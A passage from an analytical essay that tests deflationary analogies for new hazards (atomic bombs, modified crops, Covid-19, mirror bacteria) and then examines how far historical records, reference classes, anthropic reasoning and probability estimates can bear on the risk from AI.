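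Defenders had also relied on wearing the attacker down. An air force that loses a tenth of its bombers on every raid, and cannot replace them, has about 12 left of every 100 after 20 raids. Such losses protect a city only if destroying it takes months, and a single plane carrying an atomic bomb could destroy one. An attacker might also accept the loss of the plane and crew, which would allow a one-way flight and greatly extend the bomber's range. Brodie cited an estimate that atomic bombs would soon cost about $1 million each, less than two of the smaller B-17 bombers. If a country had 5,000 bombs and needed 500 to ruin its enemy's industry, it could lose nine out of ten and still have enough.

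Admiral Chester Nimitz offered a more general reassurance in October 1945, saying that people had so far always found a counter-weapon or a defence. Brodie thought this was bad history. After five centuries of firearms, soldiers still had no complete protection against bullets. The British had believed that depth charges and underwater detection had solved the submarine problem, yet submarines sank more than 23 million tons of shipping in the Second World War. People called a defence successful if it made a weapon less effective, which had usually been enough until 1945.

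The safeguard became weaker still as the bombs grew in number and power. The United States had about nine in 1946 and more than 18,000 in 1960. De Seversky had played down the planned hydrogen bomb by arguing that a weapon a thousand times as powerful would have only ten times the radius of destruction. But ten times the radius means a hundred times the area. A hundred times the area destroyed at Hiroshima is 470 square miles, more than the 365 that Brodie gave for all of New York City. In March 1954 the United States tested a bomb roughly a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

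No country built a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack. Governments relied instead on deterrence, the threat to retaliate so destructively that nobody would attack first. Brodie had argued for this in 1946. In a passage reprinted by Air Force Magazine, he wrote that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

Many of the alarming predictions were wrong too. William Laurence, the science writer of the *New York Times*, wrote that without immediate controls the bomb would inevitably destroy civilisation. *Letters on Blackett's book* (Torrey, 1949) pointed out that Laurence thought 50 bombs would decide a war with the Soviet Union, whereas the physicist Patrick Blackett thought it would take thousands. A later critique from the Hoover Institution objects that *The Absolute Weapon* generalised from two flimsily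 built cities that had taken no precautions, and that a bomb of that size may do little to a hardened target. De Seversky's comparison was therefore more reasonable for a war with a few small bombs, the only kind of atomic war possible in 1946.

The political scientist John Mueller made a deflationary argument about the political effects of nuclear weapons rather than the damage they do. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the great powers would probably have avoided another world war even without nuclear weapons, because they remembered the last one, the victors were fairly content with the result, and even a conventional war could have ruined them. He compared the added deterrence to the difference between jumping from a fifth-floor window and jumping from a fiftieth-floor one. The higher jump is worse, but few people who value their lives would make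 either.

If Mueller is right, nuclear weapons changed the likelihood of war much less than most people believe. His argument is hard to test because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without them. It also doesn't support de Seversky's reliance on air defence. Mueller argues that people were safe because their leaders did not want a major war, which would offer little protection if one began by accident.

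### Modified crops as ordinary breeding

Deflationary arguments about genetically modified crops have a much better record. Plant breeders had been altering crops for centuries by crossing them and selecting the offspring. In the 1970s and 1980s biologists learned to insert individual genes, including genes from unrelated species. The National Research Council's *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989) concluded that "no conceptual distinction exists" between the two ways of modifying plants and microorganisms. On this view, regulators should judge a plant by its traits and where it will grow, regardless of how it was modified.

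The report gave a specific reason for thinking that old experience applied. A cross between two plants mixes thousands of genes, most of them poorly understood. Molecular methods, as the National Academies explained, usually changed only a few well-studied genes. So far those genes had also produced traits that breeders knew from earlier crops.

The safeguards were familiarity and confinement. Breeders had tested hundreds of millions of plant varieties in the field over several decades, and they could destroy any that turned out badly before farmers planted them. The council proposed three questions for each new test:

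- Are the organism and its environment familiar?
- Can the experimenters confine the organism?
- What would probably happen if it persisted or spread?

It warned that "Familiar does not necessarily mean safe" and defined familiarity as having enough information to judge the risk. It was more cautious about microorganisms because biologists knew less about their ecology and found them harder to confine.

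The council had examined only the environmental effects of small field trials, not human health or large-scale commercial farming. The Los Angeles Times omitted these limits from its headline, *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds*.

Ecologists could also compare engineered organisms to introduced species, some of which have become serious pests. According to *The Planned Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, an organism engineered to thrive in a new habitat is in effect an introduced species, because it will probably interact with other species in new ways. This comparison fits a hardy grass with a new tolerance for drought better than it fits maize, which can hardly survive without farmers.

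The best-known version of the argument for food came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 1993 it recommended the principle of "substantial equivalence". If a new food was substantially equivalent to an existing one, regulators could treat its safety in the same way. In practice, developers compared the amounts of nutrients and known toxins in the modified and conventional versions of a crop, and investigated any differences.

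The safeguard was people's long history of eating the conventional food. Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked this reasoning in *Beyond 'substantial equivalence'*, published in *Nature* in 1999. They complained that nobody had defined how different a food could be before it stopped being equivalent, and that similar chemistry did not prove a food was safe to eat. They called substantial equivalence pseudo-scientific and proposed toxicological tests like those for new food additives.

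Their most telling example was a soya bean that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Farmers would grow it so that they could spray it with glyphosate, which was known to alter the chemistry of soya, but the beans tested had come from unsprayed plants. Whatever the actual risk, the test had compared the old food with something consumers would not eat.

Defenders replied that the comparison was meant to guide a safety assessment, not replace one. An earlier case supports them. In the mid-1990s a seed company added a Brazil nut gene to soya to improve it as animal feed. Researchers used the comparison with known foods to decide what to look for, and tested the new bean against blood serum from people with nut allergies. They found that it contained a major allergen, and the company abandoned the product before selling it.

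Confinement proved less reliable once commercial farming began. In 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink, a maize that American regulators had approved only for animals, in taco shells. Government scientists tested people who believed the maize had made them ill and found no evidence that they were allergic to its new protein. The failure was still worrying because regulators had assumed that farmers and grain merchants would keep StarLink apart from maize meant for people. In 2004 Powledge reported in *NRC warns on GMOs again* that a National Research Council committee had warned, for the fourth time in recent years, that scientists knew too little about how modified organisms would behave outdoors. The committee recommended using more than one method of confinement in case one failed.

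*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a National Academies review of two decades of commercial use, found no substantiated evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. The review examined animal experiments and the composition of the crops. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten much less. Such comparisons could miss a small or slow effect.

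The review did find a major agricultural problem. Where farmers sprayed the same weedkiller year after year on crops that tolerated it, weeds evolved resistance. Weeds had become resistant to other chemicals before anyone modified a crop, but the new crops made the problem worse by encouraging so many farmers to rely on one product. Small field trials could not have revealed the resistance problem, because it arose from large-scale use, which the 1989 report had explicitly set aside.

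On the evidence so far, the comparison with breeding was sound for the crops that companies sold. These were domesticated plants with a few added traits, and developers and regulators kept checking for known toxins and allergens. The 2016 review similarly recommended that regulators test any plant with a new and potentially hazardous trait, whether it came from genetic engineering or conventional breeding.

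### Covid-19 as seasonal flu

On 9 March 2020, President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the previous year and nothing had shut down, while there had so far been 546 confirmed cases of the new coronavirus and 22 deaths. He told readers to think about that. In late February, Anthony Fauci and two other senior American health officials had also compared the disease to flu, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Covid-19 might eventually prove more like a severe flu season, or the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, than like the deadlier SARS.

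For an individual patient, the comparison between Covid-19 and flu was partly right. Both diseases can cause fever, cough, aches and exhaustion, and both are most dangerous to old people. An early Chinese study of about 44,000 confirmed cases classed 81 per cent as mild. Many infections never reached a doctor, so the true death rate was much lower than the 2.3 per cent in that study. In a review later in 2020, Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and Lea Merone estimated that about 0.7 per cent of those infected died. The usual rough estimate for seasonal flu is 0.1 per cent.

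Flu is tolerable each winter largely because many people have some immunity to it. Most adults have had it several times, and about half of Americans are vaccinated in a typical year. This immunity is incomplete because the virus changes, but it slows the spread. Almost nobody had immunity to the new coronavirus.

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Biggerstaff and colleagues (2014) reviewed published estimates for seasonal flu and found a median of 1.28. American health officials used 2.5 for Covid-19 in their early planning. The difference compounds with each round of transmission. After ten rounds, one case leads to about 12 new cases at 1.28 and about 9,500 at 2.5.

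A larger share of the population would therefore catch the new disease unless people changed their behaviour. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters in a country of 330 million:

| | Seasonal flu | Covid-19, no precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who fall ill or catch it | 8% | 60% |
| Deaths among them | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Total deaths | about 26,000 | about 1.4 million |

With a reproduction number of 2.5, an epidemic starts to shrink once roughly 60 per cent of people are immune. In this example, the new disease is only seven times as deadly to each person who catches it, but it kills more than 50 times as many people. Comparing only the symptoms, or even the death rates, would miss most of the difference.

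The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made a more careful case for doubt in the medical news site STAT on 17 March 2020. He rightly complained that governments were making drastic decisions with poor data. For illustration, he supposed that the virus killed 0.3 per cent of those infected and that 1 per cent of Americans caught it, which would mean about 10,000 deaths. The assumed death rate was too low by a factor of about two. The assumed infection rate mattered far more, and there was little reason to expect it to stay that low without immunity or strong precautions.

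Covid-19 contributed to about 378,000 American deaths in 2020, although people stayed at home, closed schools and wore masks for much of the year. Recent flu seasons had each killed between 12,000 and 61,000 Americans. Flu almost vanished in the winter of 2020–21, when about 0.2 per cent of the samples that American clinical laboratories tested for it were positive, compared with more than a quarter at the peak of a normal season. The precautions only slowed the coronavirus, but they were enough to stop flu because it had to spread through a partly immune population.

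The comparison between Covid-19 and flu became more accurate as people gained immunity through vaccination and infection. Yan Xie, Taeyoung Choi and Ziyad Al-Aly found that in American veterans' hospitals in the winter of 2022–23, about 6 per cent of patients admitted with Covid-19 died within 30 days, compared with nearly 4 per cent of those admitted with flu. In 2020 the figure for Covid-19 had been between 17 and 21 per cent. Better treatment and milder variants also contributed to the fall. The claim that Covid-19 was becoming more like flu was much better supported in 2023 than in March 2020.

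### Mirror life as another microbe

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses one form of each. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Some of the scientists had hoped to make such a cell, but the group recommended that nobody do so unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

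A deflationary reply would treat a mirror bacterium as just another dangerous microbe. Laboratories already handle plague and anthrax under strict rules. New bacteria also evolve all the time, and plants, animals and people usually survive them.

Organisms survive partly because they have defences that evolved against ordinary microbes. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that limit bacteria in soil and water also depend on molecular shape. The signatories feared that many of these defences would fail to recognise or destroy a mirror bacterium. Even an otherwise harmless microbe could be dangerous if nothing stopped it from growing, and it might infect a wide range of species.

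If that is right, our long record of surviving new bacteria is weak evidence that we would survive this one, because all of those bacteria faced the defences in question. Correction might also fail. Doctors can treat a patient and a laboratory can tighten its rules, but nobody could remove a microbe that had spread through the world's soils and oceans.

The warning has weak points. The signatories inferred the danger from what biologists know about immunity and ecology, since there is no mirror bacterium to observe. A mirror organism might struggle to feed itself because most of the food available to it would have the wrong handedness, and some parts of the immune system might still respond to it. The signatories considered these possibilities but did not think they could be relied on. They also thought that making such an organism was at least a decade away, so a ban would have few drawbacks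 for now.

In June 2025 scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risks of mirror cells, and much of the later debate has been about which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and cannot reproduce. Some may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China who works on them, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror cell remained very far off and that fear of it should not stop research on the molecules. Someone can accept his argument and still support a ban on making the cell. By late 2026 nobody had made a mirror cell, so this case has no outcome yet.

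### The surviving-safeguard test

These cases suggest testing any deflationary argument by identifying what kept the old hazard tolerable and checking whether it still operates. Osano applied the same test when objecting to the calculator comparison, arguing that a chatbot can attempt the work a calculator left to students.

- *Atomic bombs.* Cities had survived air raids because they could absorb the bombs that got through, and they could not absorb atomic ones.
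- *Modified crops.* Breeders and regulators knew the traits, could check for known hazards and could withdraw a bad variety, and for the crops on sale by 2016 they still could.
- *Covid-19.* Immunity from earlier infections and vaccines kept flu in check, and in early 2020 almost nobody had immunity to the new virus.
- *Mirror life.* Ordinary bacteria meet immune systems and natural predators that can recognise them, and many of these defences might not work against a mirror bacterium.

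Resemblance to a familiar case matters less in this test than people tend to assume. De Seversky was right that Hiroshima looked like the other burned cities of Japan, and Covid-19 did feel like flu to many patients. By contrast, an engineered soya plant can contain a bacterial gene that no breeder could have introduced by crossing plants, yet the safeguards for soya still worked.

Choosing the right safeguard is the hard part. De Seversky named air defence, which still existed in 1946, but he overlooked that it had been good enough only because cities could withstand some bombing. A safeguard may also still work against one hazard but not against another that comes with it. Checks on the composition of food, for example, did nothing to prevent resistant weeds.

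A comparison that fails the test no longer supports the conclusion that ordinary concern is enough. This doesn't mean disaster is coming, because people may find a new safeguard. Deterrence replaced air defence, and vaccines supplied the immunity that was missing in 2020. But people had to create both, and many people died of Covid-19 before the vaccines were ready.

The test is useful only if someone can apply it before the harm occurs. Brodie did so within months of Hiroshima, using published figures on the defence of London. In early 2020 anyone could have learned that people lacked immunity to the new coronavirus, even while its death rate was uncertain. The test is harder to apply to mirror life, because researchers can study how parts of the immune system respond to mirror-image molecules, but checking the defences completely would require the organism itself.

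## What a historical record can and cannot support

Applying the surviving-safeguard test requires knowing why an older hazard was tolerable. Many deflationary arguments skip this step and rely on the length of the record, reasoning that because people have lived through many alarming changes, they will probably live through AI. Makrehchi lists seven such changes, including the invention of writing, the Black Death, the meeting of the Old and New Worlds after 1492, nuclear weapons and the internet. He concludes that societies absorbed each one into new institutions, though he thinks AI could be an exception at the extremes.

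### A run of harmless cases

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident someone can be in a pattern that has not yet failed. His rule of succession assumes that every case has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. It also assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely before seeing any cases.

The chance of *n* harmless cases in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + 1 harmless cases in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that another harmless case will follow the first *n*. The chance that the next case will be catastrophic is what remains:

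1/(*n* + 2)

After 50 harmless technologies, the chance that the next one will be catastrophic is 1/52, or 1.9 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe among the next ten is 1 − 51/61, or 16 per cent. It would take nearly 1,000 harmless cases to bring the chance for a single new technology down to 0.1 per cent.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for most inventions, because the uniform prior makes a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe as plausible as a 1 per cent chance. Someone with good reason to think catastrophic technologies are rare would start with a lower estimate and end with a lower one. But their final estimate would then depend largely on that reason, which would need its own defence.

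The result also depends on which cases count as catastrophes. If all seven cases on Makrehchi's list were harmless, the rule gives a 1/9 chance, or 11 per cent, of the next case being a catastrophe. If *k* of the *n* cases were catastrophes, the chance becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and the diseases that Europeans carried across the Atlantic killed an even larger share of the people they reached. Counting both as catastrophes raises the figure to 3/9, or 33 per cent. Makrehchi can call them absorbed because he is asking whether institutions survived, not whether people did.

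The most important assumption in arguing from a historical record is that new cases resemble old ones. A bridge that has held 50 cars may not hold a 40-tonne lorry, and a longer record of cars would not show that it could. Laplace calculated that someone who knew only that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years could give odds of 1,826,214 to one that it would rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood the cause of day and night could be far more confident. By the same reasoning, someone who knows that the next vehicle is a lorry should be less confident than the count of cars suggests.

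### The record of natural hazards

A long record can be very informative when the hazard has stayed the same. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including causes that nobody has identified. If the risk is a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, people would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If the record starts with the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

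Other evidence fits these limits. For example, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not extend the result to new technologies, since it covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined. By the weaker of the two standards, surviving 81 years of nuclear weapons rules out only extinction risks above about 3 per cent a year. Surviving the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release rules out only risks above about 45 per cent a year, and even that assumes AI has not changed since then, which it has. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current systems,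 not to the future ones that people worry about.

The record of human survival still helps in estimating modern risks that are partly old. Infectious disease is ancient, for example, but air travel spreads it faster. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 would have to defend the claim that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. AI offers no such starting point, because there is no 200,000-year record of humans surviving an earlier version of it.

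### Which past cases count

Every count of past cases requires a reference class, and any event belongs to many. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers, who die younger than average, and to the class of marathon runners, who probably do not. Philosophers often treated this as a problem for those who define probability as frequency. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that versions of it affect the other main theories of probability. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. There is a probability of dying by 60 given that someone smokes, and another given that someone runs marathons, but there is no single probability that doesn't depend on a condition.

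Choosing comparison cases that match everything known about a case leaves fewer of them. A researcher might still find a few hundred people similar to the runner who smokes, but the class for AI soon shrinks to AI itself, which has no outcome yet. A broader class has more cases but leaves out whatever makes AI unusual.

The choice of reference class can decide the result. Someone who classes advanced AI with 50 earlier technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe, would get a risk of 1.9 per cent from Laplace's rule. Someone else might class it with encounters between one kind of intelligent being and a more capable kind, such as those in which *Homo sapiens* probably drove some other human species to extinction. If three of four such encounters ended in extinction (an invented count), the same rule would give 67 per cent. Neither class fits AI well, because earlier technologies did not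 act for themselves and the extinct human species did not design their rivals.

Forecasters face a milder form of this problem all the time. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had left before, but a forecaster could compare the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. The choice hardly matters if several reasonable reference classes give similar answers, but the answers from the two classes for AI differ by a factor of 35.

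Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, criticised a common way of avoiding these details in a 2021 post called *Taboo "Outside View"*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used "outside view" to mean predicting how a project will go from the results of similar projects rather than from its own plan. Kokotajlo complained that people had come to use the phrase for many other habits, such as extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or distrusting any claim that sounds strange. Evidence that the original method works does not show that these other habits work. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method. Someone who says the outside view favours normality would then have to state which cases they counted and how those turned out.

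### Breaks in the record

An appeal to history also has to account for abrupt changes. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. After another change of that size, output would double about every two weeks. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode could appear within a century.

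"Weakly" is the right word, because the pattern consists of only two transitions. The figures for early output are also rough reconstructions. The fitted rate for industry implies growth of more than 11 per cent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson's work is stronger evidence that the growth rate has changed in the past than that it will change again on any schedule.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treated the acceleration as continuous in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, a larger economy grows at a faster rate, because more people and resources produce more ideas, which raise output further. Suppose the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years. Roodman's estimates implied a less extreme acceleration,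 but they still led to infinite output, with a median date of 2047.

Output cannot be infinite, and Roodman took the result as a sign that steady growth may be unstable, not as a literal forecast. His model also predicted faster growth in recent decades than occurred. One likely reason is that richer families began to have fewer children, which weakened the link between output and the number of people producing ideas. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the data for early centuries are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate steps. If it accelerated in steps, the smooth curve cannot be used to predict when the next one will come.

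AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden changes in individual technologies. It collected just under 40 trends, such as the size of ships, the height of structures and the power of explosives by weight. For each record-breaking advance, the researchers estimated how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level. They called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2020 they reported ten events that clearly met this standard, including the Great Eastern steamship and the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new class of superconductor in 1987.

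The researchers picked many of the trends because they suspected a jump in them, so the rate of ten events in fewer than 40 trends does not apply to technology in general. The size of a jump also depends on the measure and on where the analyst begins the earlier trend. If that trend is slow, any advance looks large. The study still refutes the claim that technology always improves gradually.

A jump does not always lead to a discontinuity. The Great Eastern was far larger than any earlier ship, but it failed as a passenger liner and its owners eventually used it to lay cable. Nuclear weapons did lead to a discontinuity, because they made air defence inadequate. To know whether a jump in AI would matter, we would have to know which of these cases it resembled.

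### Rival views of history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is largely about history. They call the two sides "transformationalists" and "skeptics". They say everyone has to answer three questions whose answers science cannot prove: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how long a period one may use to make predictions, and whether innovation will accelerate, stay steady or stall.

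The third question dates back at least to 1904, when the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal output doubled. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a date that has now passed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful argument. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but he thinks a steeper successor replaces each one, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. His critic Theodore Modis replies that the whole process is itself an S-curve and that Kurzweil has mistaken its middle for an endless rise. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so data from that part cannot show which of them is right.

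In 2005 Modis fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, though he did not claim much precision. But about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet. Economists have provided better evidence of slowing. A 2020 study that Fisher and Severini cite found that the productivity of research may be halving every 13 years, so research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep progress constant. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that AI could supply the extra effort.

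Kurzweil predicts a rupture because he expects an old trend, accelerating change, to continue. Deflationary arguments also project a historical pattern into the future, in their case people's record of coping with change. Both patterns can continue indefinitely only if people also learn to cope faster.

Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of argument on the transformationalists, particularly those who call the change inevitable. That is reasonable for a claim of inevitability. But a sceptic who is confident that AI will not transform society also has to answer the three questions, and someone who only wants to prepare for the possibility has much less to prove. Fisher and Severini may also separate philosophy from evidence too sharply. People can use a view of history to make predictions for the next 10 or 20 years, as Modis did, and those predictions can turn out wrong.

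### Histories that nobody can observe

Every historical record people can study is one of survival, because nobody is left to study a history that ended in extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented their own existence.

Ćirković and colleagues' basic model covers a single period in which a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those as well as on the 500 without one. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If no one could survive an eruption, every planet with people on it would have a record free of eruptions,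 however likely eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past should give no confidence at all about events that no one could survive.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replies that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, each with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal eruption in each period, and 1,000 dangerous ones, each with a 50 per cent chance. After ten periods, people remain on about 900 of the safe planets and one of the dangerous ones. Every survivor sees a record with no fatal eruptions and could not have seen any other. A survivor who knows these facts should still be almost certain of living on a safe planet.

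Thomas objects that the 5.5-fold figure describes the record a survivor should expect if the true risk is already known, whereas a geologist knows the record and wants to estimate the risk. In the geologist's case, survivors tend to have seen unusually few eruptions, but long survival also makes a high eruption rate unlikely, and the two effects cancel out. He compares the geologist to someone who flips a coin many times in front of a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Once the person has counted the heads, the dog's silence adds no information about whether the coin is fair.

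Thomas's argument seems right about the model, but some philosophers dispute his assumption that people should match their confidence to known chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome determines how many observers will exist. Whether he is right makes little practical difference to estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried several corrections for the supposed bias, and in their simplest model even the largest changed their limits on that risk by less than a factor of two. They found that the limits failed only if humans had almost no chance of developing science early, which they consider implausible.

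Ordinary survivorship bias is a greater danger for the claim that "we have always coped". Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. It would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen ten people in their youth and all of them had reached 100. Asking how today's prosperous countries handled past upheavals introduces the same bias, because those countries survived. A fair sample would include the Norse settlements in Greenland, which disappeared in the fifteenth century, and the many peoples whom colonisation destroyed. Historians can correct this bias by looking for such failures because, unlike human extinction, they left evidence.

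### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Even a careful argument for safety may contain an error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a tiny probability of disaster really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The total risk has two parts:

Total risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(unsound) × risk if unsound

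Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in the argument from precedent and thinks that, if it is sound, AI carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it is unsound, they put the risk at 10 per cent. The first part is 0.9 × 0.1 per cent, or 0.09 per cent, and the second is 0.1 × 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. The total is about 1.1 per cent, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. These inputs are only an illustration, and changing them changes the result a great deal:

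| Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.05% |

The first row is important because a bad argument for safety can have a true conclusion. If AI turned out to be nothing like the calculator, it might still be harmless for some other reason.

Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he could not have known that radioactivity keeps it warm. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese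 fisherman. For errors of calculation, Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results were flawed, largely through rounding and copying errors. As a rough guide to how often a whole argument is unsound, they use an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers are also retracted for other reasons, but many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction.

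Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the risk from the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That is far below the chance of a mistake in any human argument. An analysis of an earlier collider took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

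One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that where there is no plausible way for an action to cause disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also stress that the formula can lower estimates as well as raise them. If an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of doom, the possibility that it is flawed should usually lower the estimate.

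Having several independent arguments for a conclusion can reduce the danger of error. In the later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably also keep their electric charge, and similar black holes created by cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. If they could lose their charge, those created by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars long ago. The case for calm about AI may also seem to rest on several arguments, because schools coped with calculators, newspapers with faked photographs and factories with electricity. But if all three depended on people having years to respond, the arguments are not independent, and a faster technology could undermine them all at once.

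### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In July 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are little better than guesses. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to justify such a number. A forecaster can count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough. A scientist can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but no such theory covers technological progress and government. The third way is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

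They cite a tournament held in late 2022, in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few people changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12 per cent or more, at least 100 times the estimates at the low end of the other group.

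A forecaster's record on other questions cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, rather than a guess.

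*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough estimates, noting that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on. Officials cannot avoid choosing when doing nothing is itself an option, and rough expert judgement may be all they have. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers make forecasters accountable because others can check who was right. This holds for forecasts about AI's progress over the next few years but hardly for forecasts about extinction.

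The objection is strong enough to rule out basing a law on the 1.1 per cent figure, but it applies equally to the 0.1 per cent figure, because the claim that AI is probably safe also needs a reference class or a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a sound principle in a liberal democracy, but it determines who must justify a policy and does not reduce the risk. The formula can still help people identify what they disagree about. If two officials disagree only about how large the risk is if the argument from precedent fails, they know what to investigate.

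### Radical uncertainty

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology like AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He called this radical uncertainty. He favoured going ahead with AI, and wrote that extinction was one distant possibility among many and that people should not be very impressed that someone could describe it.

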